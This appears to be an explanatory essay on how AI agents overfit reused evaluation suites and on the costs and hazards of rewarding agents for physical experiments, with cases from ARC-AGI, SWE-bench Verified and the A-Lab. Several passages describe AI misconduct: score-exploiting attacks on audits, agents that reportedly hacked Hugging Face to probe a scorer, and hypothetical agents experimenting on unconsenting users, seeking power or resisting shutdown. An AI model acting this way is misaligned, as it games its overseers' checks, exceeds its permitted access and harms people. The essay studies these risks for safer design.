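The Ladder doesn't seem to distort results when competitors behave normally. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed. They also found little overfitting in the original competition. They suggest that people who use a leaderboard only to check whether their latest model is clearly better than their last already follow the Ladder's rule in effect. So reusing a suite isn't always harmful, but an agent trained directly on the score has a stronger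 incentive to exploit it than these competitors did.

A designer could reward an agent each time its Ladder score rises. The agent couldn't get more reward by forgetting and relearning, because it would have to beat its own record each time. But it also wouldn't lose any reward if it later forgot what it had learned, so the designer should keep a copy of the version that set the record.

Copies of an agent can weaken the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) studies participants who hold several accounts, and its bound on the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If ten copies of an agent pool their scores, the suite would therefore have to be about ten times as large to give the same guarantee. Blum and Hardt suggest instead comparing each submission with the scores already on the leaderboard, whoever submitted them.

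### 8,000 queries to a 200-item panel

In June 2026, Mittal and Gupta tested what happens when a sealed audit returns too many scores. Their attacker saw only the scores and used them to choose its next change to a model. It made 8,000 score queries on a panel of 200 items. The researchers then compared the attacker's apparent progress on the panel with its progress on fresh items.

The gap averaged 3.24 nats and exceeded the threshold of 1.64 in all 20 runs. The threshold is twice Δ, the audit's largest expected error, and the standard formula gives 1.64 for 8,000 models fixed in advance. The attacker could exceed it because each new model depended on earlier scores.

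The attack failed against larger panels. The gap crossed the threshold in all 20 runs with 800 items or fewer, and in none with 3,200 or more. This was a simplified test in which the model predicted only one cell of a grid. In the full-scale version, where the panel was large relative to the number of queries, the gap stayed below the threshold. The experiment shows that the weakness is real, but not that every 200-item audit is unsafe.

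Limiting the scores also worked. Scoring each query on a fresh subsample reduced the gap to 1.37, which is below the threshold, but the attacker still made over 40% as much false progress as before. The Ladder, rounded scores and a single score at the end each reduced the gap to zero. The comparison included only attackers, so it doesn't show how much these limits would slow an agent trying to learn honestly.

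An agent that can see the items can overfit to them without such an attack. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a panel of 24 items, it appeared to improve by 2.39 nats but got 1.50 nats worse on fresh items.

### What happened to well-known benchmarks

Public AI benchmarks show how a suite can lose its value over several years, though the best-documented problems did not come from score feedback.

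ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so that nobody can prepare for it. In the 2025 competition, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. The organisers scored entries on 120 hidden puzzles during the competition and on a different 120 for the final results, where the best entry got 24%. Voting on random answers would not work here, because a randomly filled grid is almost never right, so nearly every random entry would score zero.

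Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, nevertheless argue that AI models are now overfitting the benchmark in another way. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think the puzzles as grids of digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. It had evidently learned a lot about ARC puzzles in training.

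This doesn't show that Gemini had seen the hidden puzzles or used their scores. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or how much it helped. But they point out that familiarity with the benchmark can raise scores on hidden tasks that are too similar to the public ones. The winning entry also made heavy use of synthetic data. An agent that practices on such data may learn something general about grids, or only how ARC's designers tend to write puzzles, and we can't tell which from its score on the hidden tasks.

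A different problem affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that a model has to fix without seeing the tests that check its work. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the problem description, and others checked for features that the description didn't include.

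The second reason is that models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some problems.

These two faults make each other worse. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply the unmentioned function name, while a model that fixes the bug without having memorized it may choose another name and fail. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so further gains could depend increasingly on memorization.

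OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it did not estimate how many points this added. The case is strong evidence of leaked answers and bad tests but little evidence of adaptive overfitting, because a model can memorise a published fix without ever receiving a score. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark itself, also rates it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

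The third case, ARC-AGI-3, probably isn't overfitting, although it looks like it at first. The benchmark puts an agent in unfamiliar games without instructions, so the agent has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a hidden set of games with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% on the same set with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. The standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The adapted harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse previous work.

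If Astra had known the games from training, it would have known them in both runs, so leaked games don't explain the 37-point difference, though they could have inflated both scores. Memory is a better explanation. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapted harness when its reasoning effort was set to none. An agent may work out a game's rules and still fail because it loses its notes.

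Designers can overfit a harness to a benchmark if they try many harnesses and keep the one with the best score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the effect of retaining reasoning and condensing conversations on an earlier model's scores. Both are general features that would help with many long tasks, and two settings are a small search, so this isn't good evidence of overfitting. Freezing the harness and then testing it on new games would be a better check.

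Performance on public games may not predict performance on the hidden ones either. ARC Prize reports one competitor's comment that tests on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results. The competitor may have overfitted to the public games, or the hidden games may be different.

### The cost of a better suite

The safest method is to use fresh tasks for every score. The agent's earlier scores then carry no information about the particular answers in the next batch. But producing 100 scores, each on 1,000 tasks, requires 100,000 tasks, and checking them takes a lot of work. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and they still missed many faulty tests. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people attempted each puzzle to confirm that humans could solve it. Designers can get more use out of this work by using old test tasks for training.

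A fresh batch may also be harder than the last, making an improving agent appear to get worse. The designer can avoid this by running both the old and new versions of the agent on each batch and rewarding the difference. Unlike on a fixed audit, the sampling errors don't cancel from step to step, but they average zero, so the agent can't expect to gain from them.

Generating tasks with a program takes much less work, but the agent can overfit the program. Suppose the program produces unlimited ten-switch panels, each with a lamp that lights when two particular switches are on. There are only 45 pairs of switches, so the agent can learn to treat every new panel as a choice from a list of 45. It will do perfectly on new panels from the program but fail on one where the lamp needs three switches. Testing on more of the program's panels will not reveal this weakness, just as it would not reveal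 a shortcut that every task shares.

The designer can test for overfitting by holding back whole generators, preferably written by different people. The number of generators then matters more than the number of tasks. An agent that solves 5,000 tasks from five unfamiliar generators has shown that it can handle only five new kinds of task. If the designer keeps reusing the same five, the agent can overfit those too. In Mittal and Gupta's main experiment, the audit used puzzles from the same families as the training data, so it tested transfer to new puzzles but not to new rules.

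Secrecy keeps a suite's answers out of training data, but it doesn't prevent the attack on the coin tosses, where the agent never saw a question. It is also hard to maintain when the agent runs on another company's computers, because the designer has to send the tasks there. Chollet and colleagues call one of their hidden sets "semi-private" for this reason. Outsiders also can't find mistakes in tests they can't read. OpenAI's auditors found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading the tests, and in a secret suite such faults might have gone unnoticed for longer.

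OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experts write privately and trained reviewers mark, though it acknowledges that these need a lot of resources. Kaggle uses a method that needs fewer, scoring entries on one hidden set during the competition and on another for the final ranking. A large drop in score from the first set to the second suggests overfitting to the first.

Designers can also limit how much information a suite reveals. Dwork and colleagues prove that if everything an agent has learned from the held-out data fits into b bits, the probability of a misleading result rises by a factor of at most 2ᵇ. A sheet of random guesses has about one chance in seven billion of getting at least 600 out of 1,000 coin tosses right. After 20 bits of feedback, the probability is still at most about one in 7,000. But an exact score out of 1,000 can carry almost 10 bits, so 100 such scores could carry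 nearly 1,000 bits, and the bound then gives no protection.

The designer's choices count towards this total. Picking the best of 16 training methods by their scores on the suite uses 4 bits, even if the agent never receives a score. Training can require thousands of rewards, far more than a suite limited to 20 bits could supply. A small suite is therefore better used for a few late checks, while a different reward guides training.

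## The costs and dangers of real experiments

A program can generate new simulated tasks at almost no cost, but a physical experiment ties up equipment, uses materials and may break something. Experimenters also have to repeat it, often hundreds of times, before they can tell a modest effect from chance.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose a gripper lifts a certain block half the time, and an agent predicts that roughening its fingers will raise the success rate to 60%. The designer wants at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting one that exists. These are the usual error rates. If the true success rates are p and q, each condition needs about

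n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

trials, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the distances, in standard errors, that correspond to the two error rates. For 50% and 60% the formula gives 385, and a slightly more exact version gives 388. So the designer needs about 390 trials with smooth fingers and 390 with rough ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives 356 for telling 60% from 70%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number:

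| True success rates | Trials per condition |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 20 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 |

Testing more variables requires more trials. With ten possible changes to the gripper, comparing each one with the unchanged gripper takes 11 × 390, or about 4,300 trials. Testing all 1,024 combinations takes about 400,000.

A better design is to decide at random, in every trial, whether to make each change. Each change is then present in about half the trials, so 780 trials are enough to measure the average effect of each of the ten. But 780 trials can easily miss changes that work only together. Detecting that one change adds ten points more when another is present takes four times as many trials, about 3,100. There are also 45 pairs to check, and keeping false alarms rare across all of them requires a stricter threshold, which roughly doubles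 the number of trials.

### What robot and laboratory trials cost

*RoboDojo* (2026) reports 180 physical trials of a robot policy in 202 minutes, including scene resets. At that rate, 780 trials would take about 15 hours, and 390 trials of each of the 1,024 combinations would take 311 days without a break. *X2Real* (2026) points out that in other setups a person often has to prepare each trial, reset the scene, watch for danger and judge the result. *AutoEval* (2025) describes robot stations that run around the clock and cut human supervision time by more than 99%.

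Most researchers run far fewer trials than the formula requires. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 recent papers on robot policies and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was typical. With 20 trials per condition, an experimenter would detect a rise in success rate from 50% to 60% only about one time in ten.

Some methods reduce the number of trials needed. Testing two policies in matched conditions helps if they tend to fail in the same situations. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) says that detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 matched pairs, compared with 93 unmatched trials of each policy in the table above. *Physical AI* describes a test that lets experimenters stop as soon as the answer is clear, which saves up to 32% of trials. Arkhangelskiy recorded how long each success took and could tell some policies apart with 25 to 30 runs per object. However, this partly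 compares speed rather than success rate, and two policies can succeed equally often at different speeds.

All these figures assume independent trials. When a robot works without resets, each job starts with the scene as the last job left it, so *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) recommends treating a whole run as one observation or accounting for the dependence between jobs. Similarly, 390 lifts of one block provide good evidence about that block but very little about blocks in general.

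Automated laboratories can test many samples in parallel. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes one that tested 30 catalysts in two hours. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that Ginkgo Bioworks opened its robotic laboratory to outside researchers in March 2026, with prices from $39 per run. If every trial needed its own run, at $39 each the 780 trials would cost about $30,000 and the 400,000 trials about $16 million.

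In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues used Ginkgo's laboratory to make a protein without living cells. GPT-5 designed 29,527 mixtures over six months, and the laboratory tested each one four times. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published one. Partway through, the staff switched to a different DNA template and improved the cell extract, which may account for some of the saving.

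At first, repeated tests of the same mixture often had a standard deviation of over 40% of the average. The staff adjusted the ingredients so that the robots could measure them out more accurately, which reduced the typical standard deviation to 17%. Detecting a 10% difference between two mixtures takes about 250 tests of each when the standard deviation is 40%, and about 45 when it is 17%. Even at 17%, four tests of each mixture could reliably detect only differences of a third or more.

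### The A-Lab dispute

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) introduced the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. According to Chemistry World (2024), it ran for 17 days, performed 21 experiments a day and, by the team's count, made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the results and concluded that the A-Lab had probably discovered no new materials. They argued that its automated analysis of X-ray patterns was too poor to identify the compounds reliably. They also found that two thirds of the predicted materials were ordered versions of compounds already known in a disordered form. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the team's leaders, posted further data in the lab's defence. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples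 better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction* in 2026, after they re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and reviewers checked the work. It confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. It removed one more compound, which the team had mistakenly included in the training data. It also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

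Most of the syntheses therefore withstood scrutiny, but the claim to have discovered new materials did not. An agent rewarded for every compound that the A-Lab's software classified as new would have been rewarded for all 41. To avoid this, a designer would need someone else to check the measurements and compare the results with what chemists already know.

### How rewarded experiments become dangerous

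Large effects take fewer trials to detect, so a reward for discovery favours strong interventions. Suppose an agent is studying a chemical reaction that works half the time and thinks there is an even chance that heat matters. If heat does matter, warming the vessel by 5 degrees raises the success rate to 60%, and warming it by 50 degrees raises it to 90%. One trial at 5 degrees gives an expected information gain of 0.007 bits, while one at 50 degrees gives 0.147 bits, about 20 times as much. The agent will choose the stronger heating even if it might crack the vessel.

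Some experiments can't be undone. A simulated agent that slides into lava can start again, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a wrong command in a physical laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard. Dissolving a laboratory's only fragment of a meteorite may reveal its composition, but nobody can then examine its structure. An agent that plans ahead might account for the measurements it could no longer make, but its reward doesn't include the fragment's value to anyone else.

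Rewarding an agent for information also gives it no reason to treat a person differently from a valve. An agent that talks to thousands of users could learn a lot by giving a random half of them discouraging advice and comparing the results. Random assignment makes this good causal evidence, but the users never agreed to take part. Similarly, the quickest way to find out which services depend on a shared server is to switch it off, but the people using those services would lose access to them.

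Rewarding an agent for control gives it a reason to seek more. Empowerment grows with the number of results an agent can reliably bring about, so an agent that can switch ten machines on or off independently has 10 bits, and one that gains access to a hundred has 100. An agent that has been shut down has none. Information rewards create a similar incentive, because an agent with more instruments can run more experiments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues that self-preservation and power help with almost any goal, so we should expect sufficiently intelligent goal-seeking systems to pursue them. Whether an agent does so depends on how far ahead it can plan. In Mantiuk and colleagues' grid, the agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started.

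An agent can also investigate the scoring system, and knowing how it works may earn the agent more reward than anything else it could learn. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked primarily to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The test measured success at hacking tasks, so the incident doesn't show that rewards for discovery cause such attacks. But if agents will investigate a scorer to pass a test, a reward for information gain would give them another reason to do so.

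### Budgets and penalties

The simplest safeguard is to limit the number of trials. With only 40 trials per condition, an experiment can reliably detect a rise from 50% to 80%, but will miss most smaller effects. This limit may also make each trial more dangerous, because the agent can still get clear results by using stronger interventions. The designer therefore has to limit the strength of the interventions as well.

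Instead of a fixed budget, the designer can put a price on cost and risk. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a rule for automated laboratories that chooses the experiment with the highest value of

U + ηI − λ × cost − κ × risk,

where U is the expected usefulness of the result, I is the information gain, and η, λ and κ are weights. Suppose a bit is worth 100 points, a trial costs half a point, and the result has no other use. If heating by 50 degrees cracks the vessel 1% of the time and heating by 5 degrees never does, the agent will choose the gentler trial only if a cracked vessel costs more than about 1,400 points. If the risk is only 0.1%, the price has to be ten times higher.

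These calculations require an estimate of the risk, and such estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where there is most to learn. A designer who penalizes risk very heavily to be safe will learn little about effects that occur only under risky conditions.

An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world compared with doing nothing. This discourages irreversible experiments, but it also penalises the agent most for finding the largest effects. For example, an agent looking for antibiotics would lose reward if it found one that killed every bacterium in the dish. The designer could penalise only changes outside the dish, but the agent would then avoid experiments on effects that spread or last, such as how resistant bacteria travel through a hospital's drains, and those effects may matter most. The penalty also can't cover side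 effects that nobody measures.

### Limits, approval and simulation

Safe-exploration limits forbid some actions, such as heating a vessel above 80 degrees. If two theories make the same predictions below that temperature and different ones above it, no number of permitted trials can tell them apart. The agent's claims therefore apply only within the range it was allowed to test.

A designer can raise the limit gradually, but rare accidents are hard to rule out. After 300 trials at 85 degrees without an explosion, we can be 95% confident only that the risk is below 1% per trial. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 explosion-free trials. Practical constraints can also prevent a test. GPT-5 suggested enzymes that might have made the protein cheaper, but Smith and colleagues couldn't buy most of them, so nobody knows whether they would have helped.

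Human approval can stop a dangerous experiment that no rule anticipated. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes an AI system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns experimental goals into instructions for a robot and checks its own work, but still needs an expert in the loop. Experts have limited time, and spending one minute on each of GPT-5's 29,527 mixtures would have taken 492 hours. If reviewers approve whole batches, they may miss a dangerous detail. Reviewers may also reject experiments that look strange, including ones that would have tested a mistaken assumption they all share. Automation that removes nearly all human supervision, as AutoEval does, lowers the cost of a trial but leaves fewer chances for someone to notice a problem.

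People who step in to fix an experiment can also change it. Scientific American reports that GPT-5 once tried to fit so many ingredients into a mixture that the amount of water came out negative. The laboratory's staff made the mixture anyway, with a slightly larger total volume. The fix was sensible, but the result was evidence about the mixture they made, not the one GPT-5 had specified. Anyone scoring the model's prediction would need to know about the change.

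Running experiments in a simulator first can screen out many dangerous ones without risk. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method that combines simulated and real trials. It needs up to a quarter fewer real trials when the simulated and real results are closely correlated, but no fewer when the correlation is near zero. Only real trials can show how strong the correlation is, and it will probably be weakest for the unfamiliar effects that the agent is supposed to discover. If the designer allows a real trial only when the simulator predicts something interesting, the agent can never discover an effect that the simulator leaves out. Dangerous experiments will also pass the screening if the simulator leaves out the hazard.

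### A scientist that does not act

Bengio and colleagues propose separating the design of experiments from acting on the world. Their "Scientist AI" would have a world model that generates causal theories, giving more weight to those that are short and fit the data, and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals and no memory of earlier questions. It would suggest experiments likely to distinguish between its theories, and people would carry them out. Since it wouldn't be rewarded for outcomes, it should have no reason to seek control or resist being shut down. The proposal is a research plan, so it is not yet known whether a powerful system of this kind would remain free of goals.

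The more information an experiment was expected to provide, the more often the system would suggest it, so the system would still favour strong interventions. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a guardrail that estimates the probability that an experiment will cause harm and blocks the experiment if that probability is too high. An experiment could also interfere with the sources of the information it is meant to provide, so they suggest excluding such interference from the experiments under consideration and having the system treat its own computations as outside the world it is studying.

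The guardrail can block the experiment that would settle a question. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and one predicts a 90% chance that mixing certain chemicals will cause an explosion while the other predicts 10%. Mixing them would provide 0.53 bits of information, as much as the first press of the button that might light a lamp. But the estimated chance of an explosion is 50%, so the guardrail blocks the experiment and the theories remain equally likely. Mixing a single drop behind a shield might be safe enough, but the result would help only if the theories also made different predictions for such a small amount.

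A designer who uses a Scientist AI also gives up evidence about what a system can achieve by acting. The AI may correctly predict that a robot can lift a block, but this doesn't show whether the AI could recover if it were controlling the robot and the block started to slip. But the designer can ask the AI directly what it expects under each intervention, instead of inferring this from its choices as in Richens and Everitt's theorem.

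Waiting for people to run every experiment would be slow, so there would be pressure to connect the system to an automated laboratory. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having another program carry out its answers. A laboratory that ran every suggested experiment and sent back the results would already provide much of what this requires.
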